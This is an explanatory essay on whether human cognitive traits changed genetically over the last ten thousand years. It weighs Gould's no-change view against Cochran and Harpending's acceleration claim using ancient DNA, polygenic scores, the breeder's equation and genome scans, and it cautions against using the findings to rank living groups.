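# Did human cognition evolve genetically during the last ten thousand years?

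## What exactly is claimed, and by whom?

Biologists who study recent human evolution ask how the human genome has changed since people spread out of Africa, and especially since some of them began farming about 11,000 to 12,000 years ago. One uncontroversial change is that adults in many herding populations can digest milk, because a genetic variant that allows it spread after their ancestors began to keep cattle. It is harder to determine whether the genetic basis of thinking also changed, and for a long time the usual answer was that it had not.

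The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould gave the best-known version of that answer in an interview in 2000. "There's been no biological change in humans in 40,000 or 50 ..." he said, as quoted in *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009), a book review on the blog of the genetic-testing company 23andMe. He added that people had built all of culture and civilisation with "the same body and brain". In another interview, with the Academy of Achievement, Gould argued that successful species in general "tend to be stable for long periods of time", and that change comes mostly when a new species branches off.

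In a direct reply, *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009), by Gregory Cochran, a physicist turned anthropologist, and Henry Harpending, a population geneticist, argued that farming had sped up human evolution to about 100 times its long-run rate. They even treated people of about 1000 BC as genetically different from people today, according to *The 10,000 Year Explosion, Chapter 1* (2017), a blogger's summary with page references.

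### Three claims that come apart

Gould and the two Utah authors were arguing about three claims. The genomic claim is that natural selection changed human genomes after farming began. The cognitive claim is that some of the changed DNA affects how people think. The historical claim is that this change in thinking affected history, for instance by helping to cause the Industrial Revolution.

The genomic claim is about as secure as any in the field, at least for Europe and the neighbouring Near East. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived there over the past 18,000 years. They found 479 separate places in the genome where the probability of sustained selection exceeds 99%, so Gould's claim of "no biological change" is wrong if taken literally.

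The weak form of the cognitive claim is that genetic variants associated with higher test scores in living people became more common over time, as Akbari and colleagues report. The strong form is that people became better at thinking. The same team cautions that they measured the variants' effects in industrialised societies, and that it remains unclear how those effects relate to whatever was useful in the past. *Overwhelming evidence of recent evolution in West Eurasians*, an article in the partisan online magazine Aporia, moved directly from the weak claim to the strong one, concluding from genetic scores that ancient hunter-gatherers were "much duller" than farmers.

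The publisher's description of the 2009 book, which Zeringue (2009) reprinted, attributes three historical events to recent genetic change. According to the description, milk tolerance let the early Indo-Europeans expand, disease resistance let Europeans conquer the Americas, and new versions of neurological genes raised European Jews to intellectual prominence. Only the last explanation involves the brain, so someone could believe that a gene changed the course of history without holding any view about cognition.

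*Human natures* (Hagen 2009), an anthropologist's review of the book, retells its scenario about milk. In that scenario, one changed letter of DNA let steppe herders live on milk, dairying yielded about five times as many calories per acre as raising cattle for slaughter, and the herders multiplied and overran their neighbours. Whether or not it happened that way, such a small change to the human body could have had enormous effects.

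Many people accept only the genomic claim. 23andMe's reviewer agreed that human evolution continues, but called the book's case about Jewish intelligence "little more than a just-so story". It is also consistent to accept the cognitive claim and reject the historical one, if the cognitive change was too small to matter or came at the wrong time. The rise that Akbari and colleagues report happened mostly more than 2,000 years ago, so it is hard to use it to explain the invention of steam engines. For the same reason, Gould's second sentence can be true even if the first is false. The second amounts to the claim that human power grew over recorded history without relevant genetic change in the brain (the unchanged-brain premise), which the evolution of lactose tolerance does not contradict.

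### The genetics the dispute depends on

An allele is a version of the DNA sequence at a given place in the genome. People inherit one copy of most of the genome from each parent, so a person can carry zero, one or two copies of an allele. Geneticists say that a population has evolved when some alleles have become more common in it and others rarer.

One cause is natural selection, in which an allele spreads because its carriers leave more surviving children than other people do. The selection coefficient, *s*, measures this advantage per generation. If *s* is 1%, carriers leave on average 101 children for every 100 that non-carriers leave. Directional selection keeps pushing an allele's frequency, or the average of a trait, in the same direction. In a selective sweep, it drives a favoured allele rapidly towards the point where everyone has it. Selection can act on a new mutation or on standing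 variation, the genetic differences that a population already contains when conditions change.

Alleles also become more or less common for reasons unrelated to their usefulness. In a small village, an allele may spread simply because the families that carry it had good luck one winter, a random change called genetic drift. Migration changes allele frequencies on a larger scale, through gene flow. When farmers from Anatolia moved into Europe and mixed with the people already there, they brought all their alleles, helpful or not. Akbari and colleagues estimate that directional selection accounts for only about 2% of the change in allele frequencies in their data, so anyone who claims selection has to show that an allele's frequency changed more, or more steadily, than it would have through chance and migration.

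Mental traits add another difficulty, because no single allele affects them much. To find the many alleles with tiny effects, researchers run a genome-wide association study (GWAS). They measure a trait, such as years of schooling or intelligence test score, in a large sample of living people and search the whole genome for alleles that are more common in people with higher values. They give each allele a weight, which is its estimated effect per copy. A person's polygenic score is the sum of the weights of all the copies they carry.

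The table shows an invented score built from three alleles, each weighted in points on a test. The middle columns show how one person's score is calculated. The last two show how common each allele was in a population at two dates.

| Allele | Weight per copy | Copies in one person | Contribution | Frequency, early | Frequency, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.3 | 2 | +0.6 | 50% | 60% |
| B | +0.2 | 1 | +0.2 | 40% | 50% |
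| C | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 30% | 20% |
| **Score** | | | **0.7** | **average 0.40** | **average 0.52** |

The population average is twice the sum of each frequency times its weight, because everyone has two copies of the genome. That gives 2 × (0.15 + 0.08 − 0.03) = 0.40 at the early date and 0.52 at the late date. The average rose by 0.12 points even though no allele appeared or vanished. Real scores work the same way with thousands of alleles, and researchers can compute them for a skeleton as easily as for a living volunteer if the DNA is good enough.

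Such a score may not mean the same thing for the person whose skeleton was sampled, because its weights come from associations in modern people, who go to school and take tests. One allele can also influence several traits (pleiotropy), so selection on body fat, for example, might change a schooling score too.

### Why a universal human mind still leaves room for change

*On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) sets out in full the theoretical argument that human minds must be basically the same everywhere. It was published long before anyone could calculate polygenic scores from ancient DNA, and it became a founding document of evolutionary psychology.

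They start from the complexity of mental mechanisms. Attempts to build machines that see objects or cooperate with strangers showed how many interlocking steps these tasks take, even though people find them easy. A mechanism that complex needs hundreds or thousands of genes working together, but sexual reproduction gives each child a random half of each parent's genes. Suppose a mechanism required 50 particular alleles, and nine people in ten carried each of them. If the alleles are inherited independently, the chance that any one person has all 50 is 0.9^50, or about half of one per cent, so nearly everyone would have a broken mechanism. A complex adaptation can therefore last only if practically everyone carries all the genes for it.

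Male and female bodies are different complex designs within one species, but they are not a real counterexample, because men and women both carry nearly all the genetic instructions for both designs. A gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them.

Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait, within one population, that goes with genetic differences. Almost everyone is born with two legs, so the heritability of leg number is about zero, even though genes specify legs. Selection tends to use up the variation it works on, because the better allele spreads until everyone has it. Tooby and Cosmides therefore conclude that a highly heritable trait is usually not a complex adaptation. They suggest that most heritable differences in personality are noise, or a side effect of selection for biochemical variety, which makes it harder for parasites to adapt to their hosts.

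(Heritability is also silent about change over time. Height is highly heritable, and average heights rose in many countries during the twentieth century as people ate better.)

The argument rules out a population with a different mental design, but the paper explicitly allows for differences of degree within the same design. It gives the example of aggression: everyone may have the same mechanism for it, while some people inherit a "shorter fuse". According to the paper, the best threshold for anger is unlikely to be identical everywhere, so selection might produce differences of degree between populations. The paper calls this "a possibility", and says it would probably be slow and require long-stable conditions and relative isolation.

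The table shows why the argument doesn't apply to differences of degree. Alleles A, B and C each add to the trait regardless of the others, so nobody needs all three. Reproduction can shuffle them every generation without disrupting the trait, and selection can still raise or lower the average. How far selection moved the average in the last ten thousand years has to be measured and can't be deduced from the shuffling of genes.

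The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Hagen points out that Cochran and Harpending accept the argument about new complex adaptations but reply that it underrates simple ones, which involve one gene or a few. *Gene-culture co-evolution and evolutionary psychology* (2008), a blog post on their side of the dispute, goes further, arguing that complex traits arise by modification of existing ones and that a single mutation in a gene that regulates others can be enough. This is a fair point about turning an existing mechanism up, down or off, but it does not explain how a new one could be built in 400 generations.

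Hagen concludes that the disagreement is less about basic facts than about what counts as important. But Hagen's review is harsh about the book's evidence for cognitive change. For example, Cochran and Harpending propose that early states bred tamer subjects by weeding out aggressive people. Their evidence is that one version of a dopamine-receptor gene is rare in East Asia. That version has a small association with attention-deficit disorder, which "might" mean more aggression in adults. Hagen calls the argument shaky at best, which seems right.

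### The time scale

Arguments on this subject slide easily between "since the Ice Age", "since civilisation" and "in recorded history", which are very different lengths of time. Counting 25 years to a generation:

| Starting point | Years ago | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Gould's period of no change | 40,000 to 50,000 | 1,600 to 2,000 |
| First farming | 11,000 to 12,000 | 440 to 480 |
| First writing | about 5,000 | 200 |
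| Industrialisation | about 250 | 10 |

Most of the genetic evidence covers roughly the last ten thousand years in West Eurasia, the region Akbari and colleagues studied. Recorded history covers only the later half of that period, and less in most places, because writing took thousands of years to spread. If a trend runs across the whole period, most of the change may have happened before writing existed. Farming began in the Near East but reached Britain only about 6,000 years ago, so "after farming" refers to different dates in different parts of the region.

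Ten generations of industry is a very short time for selection, so the genetic theories of industrialisation concern selection in the centuries before the factories.

### Why the subject is politically charged

The claim that selection has recently changed human minds raises the question of whether it changed them differently in different peoples. Cochran and Harpending openly claimed that it did. Poe (2009), in *The Inconvenient Truth About Race*, took the point of their book to be that human races differ genetically in intelligence and temperament. According to Hagen, Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin both hoped to undermine the claim that racism has a biological basis. In 1972, Lewontin calculated that about 85% of human genetic variation lies between individuals within a group and only about 15% between groups. Cochran and Harpending answered that a small share of the variation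 may still include alleles that matter.

People still worry about misuse, as they did in the 1970s. The 2026 New York Times article *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* reported that papers drawing on a study of children's brain development had supplied material for racist posts and white nationalist message boards, with millions of views.

The question here is whether populations came to differ genetically from their own ancestors. Answering it does not rank living groups. Heritability within a population cannot explain why two populations differ, and GWAS weights estimated in one population often predict poorly in another. DNA from a series of West Eurasian skeletons also does not show whether the frequency of the same alleles rose, fell or stayed the same in China or West Africa over the same millennia.

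## How fast can selection change a mental trait?

A farmer can breed a heavier flock within a few generations, so Gould's picture of long stability would surprise animal breeders. The breeder's equation, which predicts the size of the increase, also applies to people.

### The breeder's equation

The formula is R = h²S.

*S*, the selection differential, is the difference between the average of the next generation's parents and the average of their whole generation. Each parent counts once per surviving child, so a mother of six counts six times and childless people are left out. *R*, the response, is the difference between the children's average and the average of the parents' whole generation. The full symbol *h²*, including the exponent, stands for heritability, which here is the share of the parents' advantage that passes to their children.

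Suppose the sheep in a flock average 60 kilograms, and the farmer breeds only from animals that average 64, so *S* is 4 kilograms. If *h²* is 0.25, the lambs will grow up to average 61 kilograms in the same conditions. The other 3 kilograms of their parents' advantage came from things that lambs don't inherit, such as a good patch of grass. Geneticists call these things "environment". *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, a mathematical paper on the formula, uses the word for any source of noise.

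The heritability in the equation must be narrow-sense heritability, which counts only the separate effects of individual alleles, because reproduction breaks up combinations of alleles. *Greater climate change adaptation potential in populations of Quercus macrocarpa*, a study of bur oaks that credits the equation to the animal breeder Jay Lush, makes the same point.

Test makers scale IQ scores to have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. For genetic change alone to raise the average by one standard deviation in ten thousand years, or about 400 generations, *R* has to be 1/400, or 0.0025 standard deviations per generation. With a heritability of 0.5, roughly what twin studies find today, *S* has to be 0.0025 / 0.5 = 0.005 standard deviations, or 0.075 IQ points. In a generation that averages 100, the parents need to average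 only 100.075.

That is a very weak pressure. It would be enough for the above-average half of the population to leave 1,013 surviving children for every 1,000 left by the other half. Halving the heritability to 0.25 would double the required pressure to 0.15 points, which is still tiny. The harder condition to meet is that the pressure must act in the same direction, on average, for 400 generations.

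### One allele, and ten thousand

The same arithmetic has a version for a single allele. The odds of an allele are the number of copies of it divided by the number of copies of its alternative, so an allele with a frequency of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. If each copy brings an advantage *s*, the odds grow by a factor of 1 + *s* every generation, like money at compound interest. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into addition, and the log odds rise by about *s* per generation:

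ln(p / (1 − p)) after *t* generations ≈ ln(p / (1 − p)) at the start + *st*

With *s* = 0.5% and 400 generations, *st* is 2, so the log odds rise from ln(1/9) = −2.2 to −0.2 and the frequency rises from 10% to about 45%. The table gives the results for other advantages, also starting from 10%. Its columns match the time since industrialisation, the first writing and roughly the start of farming.

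| Advantage *s* | After 10 generations | After 200 | After 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 12% | 14% |
| 0.5% | 10.5% | 23% | 45% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 45% | 86% |
| 2% | 11.9% | 85% | 99.7% |

Common alleles that affect intelligence have far smaller advantages than these, because each has so little effect. But the trait can still change. Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome affect it equally and that the helpful allele at each place has a frequency of 50%. The genetic variance, in units of one copy's effect squared, is then 10,000 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5,000. If the heritability is 0.5, the total variance is twice that, 10,000. The standard deviation is its square root, 100, so one standard deviation of the trait equals the effect of 100 copies.

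Everyone carries two copies at each of these 10,000 places, or 20,000 in total. To raise the average by one standard deviation, selection has to give the average person 100 more helpful copies, so the frequency of each helpful allele only has to rise from 50% to 50.5%.

Nobody could detect this shift by tracking one allele. In a breeding population of 10,000, genetic drift would typically move an allele's frequency by about seven percentage points in 400 generations, up or down, while selection would move it by only half a point. But drift makes some helpful alleles more common and others less common, so most of its effect on the trait cancels out. It would typically move the trait's average by only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 1 for selection. Selection also uses up almost none of the trait's genetic variation, since an allele frequency of 50.5% gives practically as much variation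 as one of 50%.

### New mutations or old ones?

Researchers who agree that recent human evolution was fast have disagreed about what limits its pace. Cochran, Harpending and their co-author, the anthropologist John Hawks, have stressed the supply of new mutations. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks points out that the human population grew more than a hundredfold between the age of hunter-gatherers and the age of cities. Useful mutations are extremely rare, but a population a hundred times larger produces about a hundred times as many, though most are still lost. A new mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of surviving its first generations, when it has so few carriers that it can disappear if they happen to have no children.

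David Reich, the Harvard geneticist whose laboratory produced the 2026 ancient-DNA study, argues in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* that time limits how far selection can change complex traits, because "all the variation already exists". A person with the height-increasing allele at every place in the genome that affects height would be as tall as a tall building. A population in a new environment can therefore reach a new average within hundreds or thousands of years by reshuffling the alleles it already has. Reich makes an exception for unusual traits that need one particular mutation, such as milk digestion in adults.

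For those exceptions, Reich's figures support Hawks's argument more than Reich allows. Reich counts about 30 new mutations per person and three billion positions in the genome. With eight billion people alive, every position mutates some 80 times per generation, so the supply of mutations is no longer a constraint. A population of a million has 30 million new mutations per generation, so a given position would mutate about once in 100 generations, or 2,500 years, rather than within the few generations Reich suggested. In a population of 10,000 the wait would be 10,000 generations, where Reich spoke of dozens or hundreds. The wait is shorter when several different mutations can have the same effect, as they do for milk digestion. So population growth probably did matter for traits of this kind.

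The extra mutations that a larger population produces matter much less for intelligence. In a population of a million, a new mutation starts as one copy in two million. With an advantage of 0.5%, it would take about 2,900 generations, or over 70,000 years, to reach a frequency of 50%. An allele that starts at 10% with the same advantage would take 440 generations. A bigger population produces more new mutations, but each starts out rarer, and only those with large advantages can become common in ten thousand years. Hawks accepts that most of the selection found in ancient DNA acted on standing variation, and about a third on new mutations.

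The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested another way that population growth could speed up selection. Drift is weaker in large populations, so population growth in the Bronze Age may have let selection act on advantages that had been too small to matter. Reich thought this unlikely. Drift overwhelms an advantage of 0.1% only in populations of about a thousand or fewer. The advantages that need a much bigger population are around 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and alleles with such small advantages take hundreds of thousands of years or more to spread. The selection that Reich's team measured was mostly 0.5% or stronger, which works in small populations too. Reich's argument is right for single alleles, but in a trait affected by thousands of alleles, even advantages of 1 in 20,000, as in the example above, can add up to a visible shift.

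Even strong selection can go undetected if it has had only a few generations to act. Reich recalled a 2014 study of about 30,000 African Americans, whose ancestry is on average about 80% West African and 20% European. Slavery in the Americas was a drastic change of environment, so the researchers looked for places in the genome where the proportions departed from that average. They found none beyond what chance would produce. Reich noted that selection had had perhaps five generations to act. Over five generations, an advantage of 2% per generation compounds to only about 10%, which is too little to detect.

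### Selection on schooling scores in living people

Geneticists have measured selection on mental traits directly in three countries by checking whether people with higher polygenic scores have more or fewer children. In all three, alleles associated with more schooling are becoming rarer.

The best data come from Iceland. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) combined the DNA of 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975 with a national genealogy that records nearly everyone's children. Their genetic score for years of schooling used weights from 278,948 people outside Iceland. The score explained only 3.74% of the differences in schooling among Icelanders, but women whose score was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children on average, and men 0.054 fewer, mainly because they became parents later.

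The women had 2.84 children on average and passed on half of each child's genes, so selection among women lowered the next generation's average score by 0.084 / 2.84 / 2 = 0.015 standard deviations. Selection among men lowered it by another 0.010. People with high scores also had their children later, which slows the spread of their alleles further. Given both the number and the timing of children, the expected fall was 0.0104 standard deviations per decade.

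Kong and colleagues checked this against the scores of 129,808 people born between 1910 and 1990. The average score fell by 0.018 standard deviations per decade. That seems too steep, because people with high scores live longer, so the oldest participants had higher scores than was typical of their generation. Among people born from 1940 onwards, the average fell by 0.012 per decade. The team's final estimate was 0.010 per decade, or 0.1 standard deviations per century.

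The loss of 0.1 standard deviations is in the score, and one standard deviation of the score went with 3.8 IQ points, so the measured loss is less than half an IQ point per century. Kong and colleagues also estimated the loss for all the alleles that affect schooling, including those that the score misses. If these alleles together explain 30% of the differences in schooling, and if they affect fertility and IQ as the measured ones do, the loss is 0.3 IQ points per decade. Most of that larger figure comes from the assumptions. In a pooled analysis, actual IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978 (the Flynn effect), ten times as fast as the estimated genetic decline.

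*Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (Beauchamp, 2016) studied people of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. The results implied that selection was reducing schooling by about 1.5 months per generation, though actual schooling rose by far more than that. Beauchamp warned against projecting the rate beyond a single generation.

In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) compared family size with 33 polygenic scores in 348,595 white British participants in UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. All were past the usual age for having children. The schooling score was falling by 0.030 standard deviations per generation, almost exactly the Icelandic rate, and the score for cognitive ability by 0.014. Volunteers are not typical of the country, and weighting the sample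 to resemble the whole population increased the effects by 48% on average.

Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, tried to correct for noise in the scores, because that noise makes selection look weaker than it is. Among 8,827 white Americans, they estimated that the full genetic component of cognitive performance was falling by 0.055 standard deviations per generation. Multiplying this by the square root of the heritability, 0.51, gives a fall in the trait itself of 0.039 standard deviations, or about 0.6 IQ points, a figure they call a guess. Using the participants' siblings and grandchildren, they found much the same pattern of selection one generation earlier and one later, so it began before the American welfare state.

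If the guess is roughly right, the rate is about fifteen times the 0.0025 per generation that the worked example requires. Even the plain measured rate in Iceland would move the schooling score by a standard deviation in a thousand years if it continued. So selection on alleles linked to thinking can easily be fast enough, although in all these cases it lowers the scores.

### Why such speeds rarely last

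A rate measured over a century usually can't continue for a hundred centuries, because the direction of selection depends on how people live. In many countries, people with higher incomes had more surviving children before industrialisation and fewer afterwards, according to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, a review of the genetics of social class. Akbari and colleagues note that Iceland's twentieth-century trend is opposite to the long-term rise they found in ancient DNA. The direction may already be changing again. *Growing divergences* (Hellstrand, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) reports that first births in the Nordic countries have recently dropped fastest among less educated men and women. If that continues, selection against alleles associated with more schooling may weaken or reverse.

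Selection can differ between groups within one society. In Britain, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that it was strongest among people with low incomes and reversed direction among women who became mothers at 22 or later. Their explanation is that a higher wage makes children easier to afford but also increases the earnings lost by taking time off work, and that this loss affects the poor and single parents most. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports selection on schooling in opposite directions in men and women. Men and women carry most alleles equally often, so opposite pressures partly cancel.

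Trade-offs can also slow selection. Reich suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the alleles linked to schooling may shift people between having many children and having few but investing more in each. Neither strategy is best everywhere, so selection could favor one and then the other for millennia. Reich admitted to "waving my hands", but Kong and colleagues found an allele that fits his idea. It marks an inversion, a flipped stretch of DNA, on chromosome 17, and people who carry it tend to get less schooling. Other researchers have linked the inversion to a smaller skull volume and more neuroticism. Its carriers in Iceland nevertheless have more children and have them earlier.

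It is also hard to tell which trait selection is acting on. In Iceland, the schooling score had no relation to the number of children once the team left out births to mothers of 21 or younger and fathers of 22 or younger. Selection may therefore have acted on early parenthood and changed the frequency of schooling alleles only as a side effect. *Genetic and Phenotypic Associations of the Polygenic Score of Delay Discounting* reports that the schooling score overlaps heavily with a score for delay discounting, the tendency to prefer a small reward now to a larger one later. In the ancient data, the alleles that raise the schooling score are largely the ones that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes. If a trait changes only because selection acts on another trait, it will stop changing or reverse when selection on the other trait does.

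The breeder's equation fails when the environment causes both the trait and the large families. Suppose rich parents feed their children better, so that more of them survive and all of them grow taller. The tall then leave more descendants than the short, and *S* is positive, but no allele for height needs to become more common. A safer method, from the geneticist Alan Robertson, uses only the genetic part of the link between the trait and reproduction. *Micro-evolutionary response of spring migration timing in a wild seabird* applies both methods to the birds' arrival dates.

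In humans, a trait and the genes associated with it can be linked to family size in opposite directions. Among Icelandic men with the same genetic score for schooling, each extra year of actual schooling went with slightly more children. Among men with the same amount of schooling, a higher score went with fewer children. Someone who knew only the men's schooling and family size would have inferred the wrong direction of genetic change. Theories that start from the large families of the rich in pre-industrial England could be wrong for the same reason.

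Ten thousand years is therefore long enough for selection to have changed human thinking genetically, but that isn't evidence that it did. A surplus or deficit of 13 surviving children per thousand is too small to notice in a village or a parish register. The equation is equally compatible with a rise of one standard deviation, a fall of one, or a series of reversals that left the average where it began.

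## Did human evolution speed up after farming began?

Geneticists can't tell from arithmetic whether selection acted, so they look for its traces in DNA. In 2007 ancient DNA was still scarce, and most geneticists studied the DNA of living people. That year Hawks, Cochran, Harpending, Eric Wang and Robert Moyzis published *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, the source of the claim that evolution sped up a hundredfold.

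### How a stretch of DNA reveals a recent rise

A new mutation appears on one copy of one chromosome, among whatever alleles surround it. At first, copies of the mutation are inherited together with those alleles. But when the body makes eggs and sperm, the two copies of each chromosome swap pieces (recombination), so the original stretch around the mutation gets shorter over the generations. Its length can therefore be used to estimate the mutation's age. In a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters, the chance of a swap is about half a per cent per generation. After 100 generations, 0.995^100, or 61%, of the mutation's copies still have the whole original stretch around them. After 400 generations 13% do, and after 2,000 practically none.

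Genetic drift takes far longer than that to make an allele common. In a breeding population of 10,000, an allele that drift has carried to a frequency of 22% is on average about 17,000 generations old. A mutation with a 2% advantage reaches that frequency in about 430 generations. So if an allele is common and its copies still share a long stretch of DNA, selection probably made it common.

The 2007 team applied this idea to the HapMap, a catalogue of several million variable places in the genomes of people with northern European, West African and East Asian ancestry. They compared the two alleles at each place and looked for cases where only one sat in a long preserved stretch of DNA, because in parts of the genome that rarely recombine, long stretches would be preserved around both. They found more than 3,000 such places in the West African sample, 2,800 in the European and 2,300 in the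 East Asian, according to Hawks's *Our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*.

The method only worked for alleles with frequencies between about 22% and 78%. An allele with a 2% advantage takes 430 generations to reach that range and only about 130 to cross it, so for every allele the team could detect, there should have been several that were still too rare to detect. The method also missed nearly all selection on standing variation. When selection begins to favour an old allele, its copies are already surrounded by many different sequences, so no single long stretch of DNA becomes more common along with it.

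### Where the hundredfold figure comes from

Most of the favoured alleles seemed to be around 10,000 years old. Fewer were 40,000 years old, and fewer still 80,000. This pattern alone isn't evidence that evolution sped up, because older favoured alleles could have become too common for the method to detect. The team therefore asked what ages they would expect to find if new alleles had always come under selection at the same high rate.

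After allowing for alleles it couldn't detect, the team estimated that about one new favoured mutation had arisen every two years in recent times. Humans and chimpanzees have each evolved separately for about six million years, which makes 12 million years in total. If the recent rate had held throughout, about six million favoured mutations should now distinguish the two species. But their proteins differ by only about 40,000 amino acids, and Hawks guesses that perhaps a third of those changes were adaptive.

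Six million divided by a third of 40,000 is 450. Hawks adds an unspecified number of favoured changes outside the protein-coding parts of the genome and arrives at a roughly hundredfold acceleration. That figure is very rough, because it implies 60,000 adaptive changes in all, most of which nobody had counted. In *How human evolution has been speeding up* (2026), Hawks describes the same increase as "an order of magnitude", or tenfold.

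When an allele sweeps through a population, it carries nearby DNA with it and wipes out the variation there. If sweeps had always been as frequent as the recent rate implies, a person's two copies of the genome would differ at less than a tenth as many places as they do, and there would be nearly 100 times as many long shared stretches of DNA at high frequency. This test needed less guesswork than the previous one, and it is strong evidence against a constant rate, provided that favoured alleles usually keep spreading until everyone has them.

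The team proposed that evolution sped up because a growing population produced more mutations, and because new foods, diseases and settlements made more of them useful. Growth alone isn't enough, since a large population that already fits its surroundings has little to gain from further mutations. According to Hawks, this is why abundant species don't always evolve quickly.

The acceleration in the paper began 40,000 years ago, long before farming. The favoured alleles are older on average in the African sample than in the European one. Hawks attributes this to Africa's larger population during the Ice Age and to Europe's later population growth under farming.

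Hawks also gives an example from insects. Flies that get low doses of pesticide in a laboratory tend to become resistant through slight changes in many genes. When farmers spray a large area, flies sometimes appear with a single mutation that makes them completely resistant. Perhaps one fly in a billion has this mutation, so a laboratory population would never produce it. In the 2007 model, the human population boom likewise made rare helpful mutations more likely to appear.

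In a University of Wisconsin–Madison press release, Hawks went much further, saying that people today differ more from people of 5,000 years ago than those people differed from Neanderthals. This is plainly false for the genome as a whole, because the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated more than half a million years ago. It could be true only of the number of recently favoured mutations.

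### From changed genes to changed minds

Hawks gave metabolism, diet and defence against disease as examples of what the favoured genes do, but work on their functions had barely started. In their 2009 book, Cochran and Harpending treated farming as the main turning point and extended the argument from milk digestion and malaria resistance to mental traits, including tameness under early states and the intelligence of European Jews.

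Linking recent selection on any one gene to cognition takes several steps. A genome scan flags a stretch of DNA that may contain several genes, so researchers first have to work out which allele selection favoured. They then have to show that the allele changes what the gene does, that this change affects thought or temperament, and that the allele spread because of that effect. An allele that alters both the brain and the immune system, for example, may have spread because it protected children from infection.

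Researchers have completed these steps for milk digestion, but when the book appeared in 2009, they had done so for almost nothing else. That year, Coop, Pickrell and colleagues pointed out in *The Role of Geography in Human Adaptation* that for most signals in the scans, nobody knew what the variation did, and often not even which gene was involved. Many genes are active in the brain, so if selection changed thousands of places in the genome, it very probably changed some that affect the mind. But we can't tell from the number of signals how large the mental effects were, or whether they made people cleverer, calmer or neither.

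### Very few sweeps finished

Coop and colleagues had a more basic objection. If strong selection were common and lasting, people on different continents should by now have completely different alleles at many places in the genome. A new allele with a 1% advantage has had time to reach nearly everyone in a population since the ancestors of Europeans and East Asians separated, and one with a 0.5% advantage has had time since the ancestors of Africans and non-Africans separated.

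The team examined over three million variable places in 210 people from the HapMap, and 640,000 places in 938 people from 53 populations. In the whole HapMap, only 13 alleles that change a protein differed in frequency by more than 90 percentage points between the Yoruba of Nigeria and East Asians. In a more evenly chosen subset of the data, from a search of about a tenth of the genome, the researchers counted all regions with such large differences, whether or not they changed a protein:

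| Populations compared | Regions with a difference above 90 points |
|---|---|
| Yoruba and East Asians | 76 |
| Yoruba and Europeans | 33 |
| Europeans and East Asians | 6 |

Large differences were more common in and near genes than elsewhere, so selection probably caused many of them. But even favoured alleles were mostly distributed according to ancestry. One allele for lighter skin is nearly universal from Europe to Pakistan and rare elsewhere, regardless of latitude.

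Hernandez and colleagues (2011) looked for finished sweeps in another way. Some DNA differences between humans and chimpanzees change a protein, and others leave it the same. If the protein-changing differences had often spread by sweeps, people today should have unusually little variation around them. *Contributions of Protein-Coding and Regulatory Change to Adaptive Molecular Evolution*, a study of wild mice, reports that Hernandez's team found that variation in humans dipped about equally around both kinds of difference. The mouse researchers found the same pattern in mice, but warned that the test has little power in mammals because each dip is so wide that it overlaps with the effects of neighbouring genes.

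Later work with a fuller model supports the same conclusion. *Broad-scale variation in human genetic diversity levels is predicted by purifying selection* used the removal of harmful mutations to predict how genetic diversity varies along the genome. Adding sweeps to the model did not improve the prediction, and the estimated share of human substitutions that had left a visible sweep was about zero. A similar method had found sweeps in fruit flies.

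These results are consistent with the 2007 paper, whose argument depends on a shortage of finished sweeps. If finished sweeps were plentiful, selection could always have been fast. The count of finished sweeps mainly reflects selection before farming, because a sweep that began with farming could not have finished yet. For example, a mutation that arose 400 generations ago in a population of 10,000, with an advantage of 2%, would have reached a frequency of only about 13% today. Coop and colleagues found that most of the nearly universal East Asian alleles are also common in Native Americans, so these alleles had probably spread before people settled the Americas some 15,000 years ago.

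The serious challenge is to the assumption that favoured alleles keep rising. Coop and colleagues suggest that an allele may rise quickly for a while and then stall, because the environment changes or because other alleles have already brought the trait close to its best value. If so, a geneticist sampling people at any time in the past 100,000 years might have found a similar number of partly risen alleles and few completed sweeps, even without any acceleration. They also suggest that many of the alleles flagged by the scans may be false positives. These explanations are hard to distinguish from a real acceleration using the 2007 data.

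### Scans of the last few thousand years

Two searches of living people's DNA covered shorter and more recent periods, and found little or nothing.

The study Reich recalled is *Genome-wide Scan of 29,141 African Americans Finds No Evidence of Directional Selection*, by Bhatia, Tandon and colleagues. It found no part of the genome with an unusual mix of ancestry. European ancestry averaged 20.4%, and the team could reliably detect a region where it fell below 18.3% or rose above 22.5%.

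An earlier study of 1,890 African Americans had reported six regions with an unusual mix of ancestry. None was replicated in the larger sample. The earlier researchers had used a threshold suitable for about 20 independent tests, but scanning a genome involves at least 1,000. When Bhatia and colleagues applied the same loose threshold to their own data, they also found six regions, none of which matched the earlier six.

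Still, with so few generations (the team assumed seven), only strong selection can be detected. The smallest advantage the team could reliably detect was 1.9% per generation for having one ancestry rather than the other at a given place in the genome. If a useful allele had a frequency of 60% in one ancestral population and 40% in the other, ancestry would be a poor guide to who had the allele, and the allele itself would need an advantage of nearly 10% to produce the same effect. The study would have missed selection as weak as that discussed for mental traits.

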